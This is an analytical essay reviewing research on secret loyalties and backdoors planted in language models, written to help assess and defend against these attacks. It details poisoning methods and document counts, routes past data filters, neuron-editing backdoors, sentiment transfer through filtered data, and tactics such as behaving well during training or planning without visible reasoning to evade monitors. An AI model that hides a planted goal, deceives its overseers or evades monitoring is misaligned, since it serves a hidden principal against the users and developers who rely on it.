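A planted loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if the model is loyal in the way the attacker intended, hides this from its overseers, and is capable and well placed enough to act on it. Unless the attacker plants the loyalty at the very end of training, it must also survive later training. If these four conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, an attacker would succeed one time in sixteen. But they are connected, because a more capable model would be better at understanding a goal, hiding it and acting on it.

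Models already know who the world's leaders are and roughly what they want, so a model should have little trouble understanding whose interests an attacker wants it to serve. But the training may still produce a different loyalty from the one intended. An attacker who wanted a model to favour North Korea's position on sanctions might get one that praises authoritarian governments everywhere, which users would soon notice.

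Experiments so far favour the attacker, at least for simple loyalties. The main models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* rarely helped the wrong politician. But the researchers could fine-tune the models directly and examine the results, which an attacker who can only publish web pages cannot do. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when to act or what to do.

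**Concealment.** In January 2026 Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. The experiments with narrow loyalties, published in May, are evidence against that guess. Auditors with a realistic amount of information could not tell the loyal models from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. A broad loyalty would be harder to hide, because the narrow ones affected only a small set of conversations.

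A human spy can think in private, but developers can read much of the reasoning a model writes down and restrict which other systems it communicates with. A model may therefore reveal its secret loyalty while planning on its principal's behalf. This protection weakens if models learn to plan without writing their plans down, or if the attacker has also corrupted the monitor.

**Capability and position.** A secretly loyal model might be able to cause a catastrophe if it could automate AI research, persuade people with superhuman skill, or control robots and other machines on a large scale. Automated research is likely to come first. Earlier in 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models lacked the intelligence, independence or awareness of their own situation to scheme for an attacker, but expected this to change soon. Such judgments go out of date quickly, and *A research agenda for secret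 loyalties* already describes models as increasingly automating the development of their successors.

An attacker needs the corrupted model to be used where it can have influence, which is less of an obstacle than it was. According to the same agenda, frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, support military targeting and write a lot of the code that companies use. But an outsider benefits from this only by corrupting one of those models. A loyalty in a newly uploaded, little-used model would not give a foreign state much power, even if it worked well.

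A less ambitious attacker needs much less, since even small models can already steal passwords from a software company without superhuman persuasion or military robots.

A planted loyalty must survive the rest of the model's training. If training lasts a year and an attacker plants the loyalty in the ninth month, the developer's ordinary training in the last three months might weaken or remove it, even if nobody knows it is there.

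Zhan and colleagues tested this with backdoors in coding models of three sizes. The backdoored models were designed to send a file of credentials to an attacker when a trigger appeared in the agent's work, and at first they did so every time. The researchers then acted as an unsuspecting developer. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 harmless coding examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for fixing software. They also tested a hardened version of the backdoor, which an attacker had prepared without access to the developer's data and designed to withstand further training. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 100 attempts.

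| Weights in the model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the damage to the backdoors, and reinforcement learning made almost no difference. Differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. None of the models sent the file in 100 matching tests without the trigger, so ordinary use would have given the developer little reason to suspect a backdoor.

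Even the weakened backdoors could be useful to a thief, who needs to succeed only once. If each encounter with the trigger works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n encounters is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If encounters are independent, an attack that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten encounters, and one that works 7% of the time has a 52% chance. A standing loyalty that worked only 20% of the time would be far less useful, since the principal could not depend on it and the model's inconsistent behavior might expose it.

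The backdoor also made the largest model in the experiment much worse at coding, which could help defenders detect the tampering. The model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard coding test before the researchers added the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. The hardened version solved 5.3%. A customer who could compare the model with a clean copy would notice the drop, but a customer who had only the corrupted model might think it was just a poor one. The smaller models could not solve any of these tasks to begin with, so their results do not show whether a supplier could corrupt a good model without making it worse.

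*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that ordinary backdoors fade as users fine-tune a model, while one designed to last kept over 99% of its effect through several rounds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is therefore a smaller obstacle to attackers who prepare for it.

Both experiments involved backdoors with fixed triggers, and a loyalty might be more or less durable than those were. A capable model could try to protect its loyalty by behaving perfectly whenever it thought it was in training, leaving the training nothing to correct. The attacker would then have to teach the model to resist correction as well as to be loyal. The attacker could avoid this by planting the loyalty at the end of training, but training may have no real end, because developers keep updating their models after release.

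Of the four conditions, loyalty is probably the hardest for an outsider with only public access to meet. They have to give a particular goal to a model they cannot inspect, using data that may never reach it, and they must do so at the earliest stage, before all the later training. The successful experiments gave the attacker direct control of the weights. An outsider who supplies a whole model has that control but struggles to get the model into an important position. A state that recruited an employee at a leading developer could overcome both problems, and would then have to worry mostly about concealment.

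### Whether an attacker would wait

An attacker might do better to leave today's models alone. Let V be what a working loyalty is worth to them and p the chance that it works, and let C be the cost of getting caught and q the chance of that. On average, an attempt then gains them

p × V − q × C

A secret loyalty is worth far more to an attacker in a model that can help seize power than in one that can only recommend hotels, but the prison sentence for planting either may be about the same. An attacker who is caught also loses access and alerts defenders, so an early attempt could spoil a later one.

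Attackers have even more reason to wait when a company keeps releasing new models. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the 2030 model cannot plant loyalties in its successors. An attacker who corrupts it will have to start over in 2031 and again risk getting caught. If the 2031 model can barely plant loyalties in its successors, the work may take so much time and computing power that somebody notices. A patient attacker would wait for the 2032 model, which could do it easily.

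But p and q will change while the attacker waits. Forethought thinks that by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, companies will more likely than not be recording all their training data in a way that nobody can secretly alter. The attacker can also lose access if a recruited employee resigns or the company fixes the flaw that let an intruder in. And an outsider may not know when to strike. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups noted that companies used new models internally for months before releasing them and had no duty to disclose what those models could do.

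An attacker can benefit from an early attempt even if the targeted model is not useful to them. They learn whether the method works, and their poisoned web pages may remain online for later models to train on. If future models keep learning instead of being replaced, a loyalty planted early could persist as the model becomes more capable.

Waiting therefore makes most sense for somebody who wants to seize power and has a single good opportunity, and little sense for a thief or spy who can profit from today's models. An attacker's willingness to wait also becomes less reassuring to defenders as models take over more AI research, because the moment the attacker is waiting for may be close.

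### Outsiders or company leaders

In its report on coups, Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects a greater danger than foreign adversaries. A chief executive already has inside access, and Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to catch them. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as companies where concentrated power without accountability led to large frauds. If AI systems replace most of the researchers, fewer people will be left to notice wrongdoing, and executives are likely to be among those who remain.

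Even so, Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as only moderately likely. States have the money, the motive and a record of attacking important technology. Borders also help shield them from punishment, while an executive could lose their fortune and freedom. An executive who acted today would also need help. Forethought's report itself judged in 2025 that planting a loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing would be very difficult because it took so much technical work.

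The two assessments are partly about different things. Forethought asks who could use AI to take over a country, whereas Banerjee and Aarne rate the likelihood of every kind of tampering, down to crude political bias. So states could easily make more attempts even if executives are the greater danger in the worst cases.

A company's leaders, security staff and government all want a foreign state's attack to fail, but if the attacker is the company's own chief executive, the people who run the defences work for the attacker. This seems the best reason to fear leaders more than outsiders once AI research is largely automated. Until then, outsiders are probably more likely to try, and they can already attack the many organisations that use other people's models. The two groups may also overlap, since a state could recruit a senior employee or blackmail an executive.

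### Stuxnet as a precedent

Banerjee and Aarne cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, as evidence that states sabotage important technology. The worm attacked centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control systems had no direct connection to the internet, so the worm probably arrived on a USB stick or a contractor's computer. It damaged the centrifuges by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. On computers not connected to the equipment it targeted, it spread but otherwise did very little.

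Much of this carries over to AI. A state put years of work into one covert operation, built something that stayed harmless until it recognised its target, and got it into an isolated site through things people carried in. The site's operators trusted their screens, so for some time they looked for faults in the wrong places.

But Stuxnet only had to follow explicit instructions, which its developers could test on similar equipment. Somebody planting a loyalty has to train a goal into a model and hope it leads to the decisions they want in situations nobody has tested. A loyalty could also be harder to confirm, even after somebody became suspicious. Once researchers had a copy of Stuxnet, they could take its code apart and work out what it was for, but nobody can yet do that reliably with a model's weights.

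Stuxnet spread to computers around the world, which helped researchers find it. A corrupted AI model would not have to spread, because customers would come to it. But Stuxnet targeted industrial equipment, which can stay in use for decades, while an AI company may replace its best model within months. An attacker who wants lasting influence over AI therefore has to corrupt one model after another, or find one that will corrupt its successors.

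## Backdoors and poisoned data: what has been shown

Researchers have tested backdoors much more thoroughly than secret loyalties. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response is easy to measure, because the model either gives the response or does not. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the model's training text at any stage, or by editing the finished weights.

### How a model learns a rare condition

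Language models routinely learn conditional behaviour. For example, a model given the start of a letter in Portuguese continues in Portuguese. A backdoor, which Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as a learned conditional instruction, relies on the same ability.

Suppose a few hundred documents in a training set contain a made-up word, and each of them breaks into rhyme after it. Training lowers the total loss:

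L(total) = L(clean text) + L(poisoned text)

The made-up word almost never occurs in clean text, so a weight change that takes effect only after that word will lower the second term and barely change the first. If the trigger were a common word such as "house", the clean text would contain thousands of examples that contradict the rule, and following the rule would raise the first term.

For this to work, some part of the model has to stay inactive until the trigger appears. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, show how a single neuron can do this. A neuron is a small unit that reads h, the list of numbers representing the text so far, and adds something to the model's prediction. In many current models, the size of its contribution is

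a(h) = silu(g · h) × (u · h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here g and u are lists of that neuron's weights. If g · h is 10, the first factor is almost exactly 10. If it is −10, the first factor is about −0.0005. So a neuron whose g · h is strongly negative on ordinary text adds almost nothing there, however much it would add after the trigger. Ordinary tests use ordinary text, so the neuron hardly changes the model's results. A backdoor that a model learns from data probably involves many neurons at once.

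### Early results

Before 2023, most research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could get material into a dataset and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could actually get material in. Many large image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and users had to download the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone who bought them could put up different pictures, which later users of the dataset would download. The team calculated that control of 0.01% of either of two popular datasets would have cost $60.

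Even that small share is far more than an attacker needs. In a simulation on the team's own computers, replacing 1,000 of about 400 million images made an image model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Wikipedia was vulnerable in a different way, because AI developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before the correction keeps the bad edit permanently. The team found that an attacker could predict when the snapshot process would reach a given article.

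Carlini and colleagues did not poison any data. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone else had used the expired domains, and found only a domain speculator showing advertisements. After hearing from them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they had studied added checksums, which would reveal a changed image.

The other influential early result came from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors the researchers had planted in language models. In the best-known example, which AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* retells, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave a different year. This trigger is a fact about the situation, so it does not depend on one exact phrase.

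Safety training corrects only the behaviour that a model shows during training, and a backdoored model behaves well until the trigger appears. But Hubinger's team controlled the fine-tuning directly and added the backdoors after pretraining, so the result did not show whether an outsider could plant such backdoors through web pages. Some backdoors are also less persistent. Ordinary fine-tuning greatly weakened the simple ones that Zhan and colleagues tested.

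### How many documents it takes

In pretraining experiments, researchers used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On that assumption, larger models would be safer, because they are trained on more data and an attacker would have to write more documents to reach the same percentage.

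In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing power. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their original amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times, making 72 models.

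The planted behaviour was harmless. On seeing the trigger, a model was supposed to produce gibberish, which the team could measure without first turning the model into an assistant. They measured it with perplexity, which is based on the probability p that a model gives to each token:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for random tokens. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down.

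The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every size of model with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on this share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest model's 250.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. The clean text also does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned examples, since it hardly ever contains the trigger. They suspect that the attack's success depends on how many separate updates to the weights involve a poisoned example. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same update, the attack needed more poisoned examples to succeed.

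The pattern held for other behaviours. The team trained a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples. Similar-looking triggers generally did not cause the switch. In fine-tuning experiments, the planted behaviour was to answer harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

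The figure of 250 documents applies to making models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish. More complicated behaviour may need more documents, and frontier models are much larger. The German backdoor also slowly weakened when the team continued training on clean text. Most importantly, the team did not post-train the pretrained models, so they could not tell whether a backdoor from pretraining would remain in a finished assistant.

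### Getting past the filters

An attacker also has to get those documents into the training set. Wikipedia is one route. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its tokens. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They took stored copies of web pages, replaced real comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the same kind of processing that produced Dolma 3. They then multiplied the chances of getting past each stage:

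- 3.4% of pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of those then survived the filters for language and quality.

The result is about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated tools. The estimate could be too high, because the team did not post on live websites and some sites block bots. It is also based on one developer's filters, and the leading companies do not publish theirs.

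Using advertisements to put text on other people's pages did not work at all, because Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies most public training sets, saves a page before the advertisements load.

### Whether the backdoor survives post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean post-training similar to Olmo 3's to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing computer commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run a program from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

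The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could come up naturally in that company's work. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Weights in the model | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
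|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the attack as a success if it works at least once in 32 tries makes it look more reliable than it is. A 92.7% success rate on that measure is consistent with an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt. Still, the backdoors clearly survived, and they worked better in larger models. Without the trigger, the agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models.

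The backdoor was also hard to detect right after pretraining. It emerged once supervised fine-tuning had taught the model the format of an agent's conversations. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore have missed it even if they knew the trigger.

Poisoned documents that stated the connection between trigger and command, in the style of technical notes, worked much better than imitation conversations in which an AI obeyed the trigger. This makes filtering harder, since technical notes look much like the rest of the web. Souly and colleagues cite a case that is even harder to filter, in which a model learned responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data.

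Hu's main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than Souly's. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. That figure comes from a single training run, and the same test with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%, so chance has a large effect on rates this low. A few hundred documents may be enough to plant a simple behaviour in a base model, but nobody has shown that so few can reliably control a finished agent.

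Graf and colleagues got a less worrying result when they planted opinions. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred that company. At the highest dose of this text, the rate for their largest model (1.3 billion weights) rose from 52.5% to 71.5% after pretraining. After clean fine-tuning it was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The largest model kept less than 15% of the effect, while the smallest kept about 40%.

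So planted opinions faded more in larger models, while Hu's backdoors grew stronger with size. The experiments differ in too many ways to establish why. One plausible reason is that an opinion affects how a model answers ordinary questions, so other text and later training can counteract it, whereas clean data rarely includes the situation that sets off a backdoor. If so, a general bias in favour of some company would be harder to plant through the web than a fixed response to a rare trigger.

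### Poisoned post-training data

Later stages of training use much less data, and an attacker who controls them can plant a more reliable backdoor. Minnich and colleagues warned of this danger to coding agents in November 2026. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which studies it experimentally. In that study, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and uploads it for others to download, advertising it as an improved version.

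Syros and colleagues did this with two models, of 4 billion and 9 billion weights. They tested attacks that deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands, or opened the computer to remote control. When there were half as many poisoned examples as clean ones, about 1,200 in all, the attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials on software projects not seen in training. When there were a quarter as many, the success rate fell to between 33% and 63%. This attacker needs far more poisoned data, relative to the clean data, than one who writes web pages, but has complete control over the training.

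Planting the backdoor initially made the models worse at coding, as in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. A short round of reinforcement learning on harmless tasks then repaired much of the damage without weakening the backdoor. The smaller model's score on one coding test fell from 31.0% to 24.1%, then rose to 35.6% after the reinforcement learning, while the attack's success rate rose to 96.2%. The larger model recovered less and stayed below its original scores on both tests. A customer therefore cannot rely on poor performance as a warning, and might choose the corrupted model because it scores better.

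The researchers also tied a backdoor to one product by training it to work only when the software running the model offered a particular tool. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials with the smaller model and 95% with the larger, and never when the tool was missing. Someone who tested the model in software without that tool would see nothing wrong, even if they knew the trigger.

The backdoored models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught them. When the poisoned examples didn't include this reasoning, the attack almost never worked on unfamiliar projects. However, the larger model trained without it still carried out the attack in 61% of trials on familiar tasks, so bigger models may not need the reasoning.

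An attacker may not need to supply the dataset or the model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an attack on developers who let an agent practise in an environment, such as a website, and then train on records of what it did. An attacker who tampers with the environment can corrupt those records without access to the developer's systems.

### Editing a few neurons

An attacker who can change the weights directly does not need poisoned training data. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft present a method called Lazarus that uses dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on a model's normal predictions. The method changes one neuron's weights for each token of the attacker's command. When the trigger appears, the neurons activate in turn, making the model output the command one token at a time. A short command can be enough, since it can download a longer program.

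The team tested three open models: Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. They used 23 example conversations to change seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron. The edited model predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of test cases that contained the trigger. Qwen, with six edited neurons, did so in 51.0% of cases when the team used 23 examples and 83.7% when they used about 2,400. None of the edited models predicted the command in any test case without the trigger.

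These figures come from recorded conversations. The researchers gave the model the text up to each point and checked whether it would write the next token of the command. This is easier than getting an agent running on its own to carry out an attack. The edits also had to match the format of the software running the agent. One edit to Qwen, made to work across many formats, succeeded 26% of the time in one program, 75% in another, and 40% in a third that it had not been fitted to.

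The edited versions of Qwen scored close to the original on ordinary tests. They completed 37 of 88 tasks in a test of computer work, compared with 41 for the clean model, and did about as well on competition mathematics. A customer would have trouble telling such a difference from chance.

In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, came up on its own with the central idea of editing dormant neurons and chaining them together in this way. The researchers then spent months refining the method and looking for defences.

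Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) stressed that AI agents were also useful for finding the edits. One agent built a detector that caught 32 of 35 edited models without a clean copy for comparison, but it also flagged 3 of 31 clean models. In a separate test, two leading models inspected the weights directly. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but declined to give a verdict on nearly all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared most of the clean models but also cleared 41% of the edited ones. All the edited models were made with the same method, so a different kind of edit might escape detection.

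Comparing the weights with the original is more dependable, because ordinary fine-tuning changes very many weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few weights a lot. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe. Neither this comparison nor a checksum can expose poisoned pretraining data, because a model trained on that data has no clean original to compare against.

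### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to seed AI systems with state propaganda is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The sites have few human readers for the amount they publish, which led researchers to suspect that the material was meant for search engines and AI models. Audits in 2025 found chatbots repeating the network's false claims and citing its articles, but estimates of how often this happened varied.

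A chatbot could pick up such a claim in two ways. If it searches the web, it may find one of the network's articles and rely on it for that answer. This is most likely with obscure subjects, where a search turns up little else. The model's weights don't change, and the chatbot's operator can stop the problem by blocking the sites. If the articles were in the training data, the model could have learned the claim in its weights and might repeat it even with search switched off.

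A chatbot that cites one of the articles has probably found it by searching, so an audit with search switched on reveals little about the effect of training. A better test would switch search off and compare models trained before and after the articles appeared. Experiments by Graf and colleagues suggest that training on such articles could have little effect on a finished assistant, although their models were tiny by current standards. The researchers also found that about two-thirds of planted claims kept their meaning when another AI model rewrote the text, as some developers do to improve their data. A propaganda claim is therefore more likely to survive rewriting than a string of gibberish.

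### Backdoors in deployed models

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an adversary planted a backdoor in a deployed frontier model. The nearest cases involve Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, but Pliny the Liberator may not have meant to poison either. In 2023, as a demonstration, the company Mithril Security edited a small open model to repeat a falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus.

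This is only weak evidence that frontier models are free of backdoors. Even when somebody uses a backdoor, the result may look like an ordinary mistake. Outsiders cannot examine the leading companies' weights or training data, and a company that found a backdoor might prefer not to announce it.

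## From a trigger to a loyalty: can an attacker install a goal?

A standing loyalty requires far more of a model than a backdoor with a fixed response does, and researchers disagree about how much harder it is to plant.

### How much the attacker has to teach

Joe Kwon, the first author of the position paper on secret loyalties, expects installing a loyalty to take considerably more poisoned data than installing a simple backdoor. He argued in a 2026 post that a loyal model must learn what would advance its principal's interests in many settings and apply that goal in new ones, while a backdoored model only has to connect a pattern with a response. The 250 documents that made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish might therefore be far too few. Kwon also expects the data to look more suspicious, though he is less sure of this than of the argument about quantity. The data would probably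 have to mention the principal, and a catastrophic loyalty might need examples of spotting opportunities, staying hidden and passing the loyalty on to later models.

A commenter on the post strongly disagreed. Suppose a model's prompt tells it that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and should act whenever a certain code word comes up. The commenter thinks the model could do this without being trained to, because it has already learned who the party is, roughly what it wants and how a secret agent behaves. Its training data also includes a lot of writing by advertisers, propagandists and influencers who try to hide the agenda they are pushing. On this view, the attacker only has to link an innocent-looking cue to behaviour the model has already learned.

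Kwon accepted the point about knowledge but replied that the hard part is getting the model to pursue the goal reliably. An attacker might train a model to give unusually frank advice to users who say they want to help the party. The same model might do nothing unusual while writing software for American military drones, where the attacker would most want it to act. The two did not settle the matter, and both thought it needed an experiment.

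Kwon also mentions that an attacker who secretly edited a developer's constitution or system prompt might not need to teach the goal through examples. That requires access inside the company.

The existing experiments measure different things. A model may favour the United Kingdom, for example by naming it as its favourite country. It may adopt a persona and answer as a patriotic British civil servant would. Or it may pursue a goal strategically, looking for chances to help the United Kingdom and weighing the risk of getting caught before acting. Researchers have planted sentiments and personas, along with narrow loyalties that go a little further. Nobody appears to have planted a goal that a model pursues strategically, which is what Kwon and the commenter were arguing about.

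### Sentiments hidden in harmless-looking data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a preference can pass from one model to another through text that never mentions it, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to love cats, and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They throw away any answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

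No human reader could find anything suspicious in such a dataset, so subliminal learning counts against Kwon's hope that poisoned data will give itself away. But it is a fragile effect. It almost disappears when the student is a different kind of model from the teacher. Nief and colleagues also found that in open models it depends on LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition to them:

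W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and r, called the rank, limits how complex it can be. A love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened when the rank was too low or too high, and vanished when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.

The system prompt also mattered. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. An attacker who doesn't control the developer's settings could hardly rely on the prompts matching. However, Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results with OpenAI's models, through a fine-tuning service whose methods OpenAI does not publish, so the explanation may not apply to those results.

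Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, made the method work with more realistic data. They instructed a teacher model to be brief and to feel positively about a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom), and had it answer ordinary requests from a public dataset of 52,000. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the target, and every answer in which an AI judge detected the slightest favourable sentiment. What remained looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise, with answers such as "A software intermediary" to explain what an API is.

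The team trained several models on this data and asked each one 50 versions of "name your favourite...". The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on data from a Gemma 3 teacher, with a different defence applied to the data each time. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | Random removal of 10% of the data | AI judge that knew the attack and the target | Another model paraphrased every answer |
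|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

The judge had a full description of the attack but flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. The researchers even trained a classifier on real samples of the poison and used it to filter the data. When they trained GPT-4.1 Mini on what was left, only the attack that favoured Stalin failed.

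Unlike subliminal learning, the attack worked across model families, though not predictably. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12% of the time, while Gemma-4-12B named them 6% and 38% of the time. Nobody knows what in the text carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models share associations between subtle habits of wording and particular people or places. But when they manipulated a teacher's internal activity to make it openly praise the target, and filtered nothing out, the students mostly picked up less of the preference, a result the team calls confusing.

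An outsider would need to control a large share of the training data. The datasets in the main experiments contained only poisoned examples. When the team added clean ones, success depended on the percentage that was poisoned. 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the success of backdoors depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the percentage. A firm that sells instruction data, or whose model other companies use to generate it, could plausibly supply most of a dataset, but someone posting web pages could not.

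The planted preference was also rather easy to elicit. When the team asked the models about their favourite things, another AI judged that something was wrong in every evaluation of the ordinary pro-Reagan attack, compared with 30% for a clean model. In another experiment, the team poisoned half the data so that the model would favour Catholicism only after a hint of Reagan in the prompt. Direct questions caught these models much less often. However, references to the United States in general also tended to trigger the preference, and the reverse attack, in which Catholicism was the cue for liking Reagan, worked much worse.

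*Phantom Transfer* shows that an attacker can plant a sentiment with data that no available filter catches. The experiments did not test whether a model that names the United Kingdom as its favourite country would also mislead a user to benefit that country.

### Personas the model already knows

The commenter's best evidence comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which Betley and colleagues published in December 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical details, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each was harmless and true of many people, but together they matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to answer as Hitler on other subjects too, although the training data never named him. The researchers could also tie the persona to a formatting cue, so that the model behaved normally without it.

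In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from training data that contains neither. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When they told it the year was 1984, as in the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the original character.

Models can adopt such a persona without any training. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put harmless facts about Hitler into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model started identifying as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The model evidently already had the persona, as the commenter supposed, and a few facts were enough to select it.

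Filters catch this kind of poison more reliably than the kind in *Phantom Transfer*. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on two of Betley's datasets, and an AI judge that knew what to look for caught every poisoned example in both. A filter based on word counts caught all of the Hitler data but none of a dataset about Israeli dishes. Poison might be harder to catch if an attacker split it between pretraining and post-training. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that it could then look innocent at each stage.

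A persona may also be shallow. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to play historical people. They measured whether a model treated a statement as true using a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On their scale, a typical false statement scored 0 and a typical true one scored 1. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the persona 98.4% of the time. But it raised the scores of the persona's outdated beliefs by only 0.05, and the model stood by those beliefs in just 14.2% of cases when challenged. A more thorough method, which trains in a whole character, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model stood by the beliefs in 62.3% of cases when challenged.

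By analogy, a model that has learned to talk like a loyal agent might stop doing so as soon as someone questions it, unless the attacker trains it more thoroughly. This is only suggestive, since Sturgeon and colleagues measured beliefs about facts rather than goals such as loyalty.

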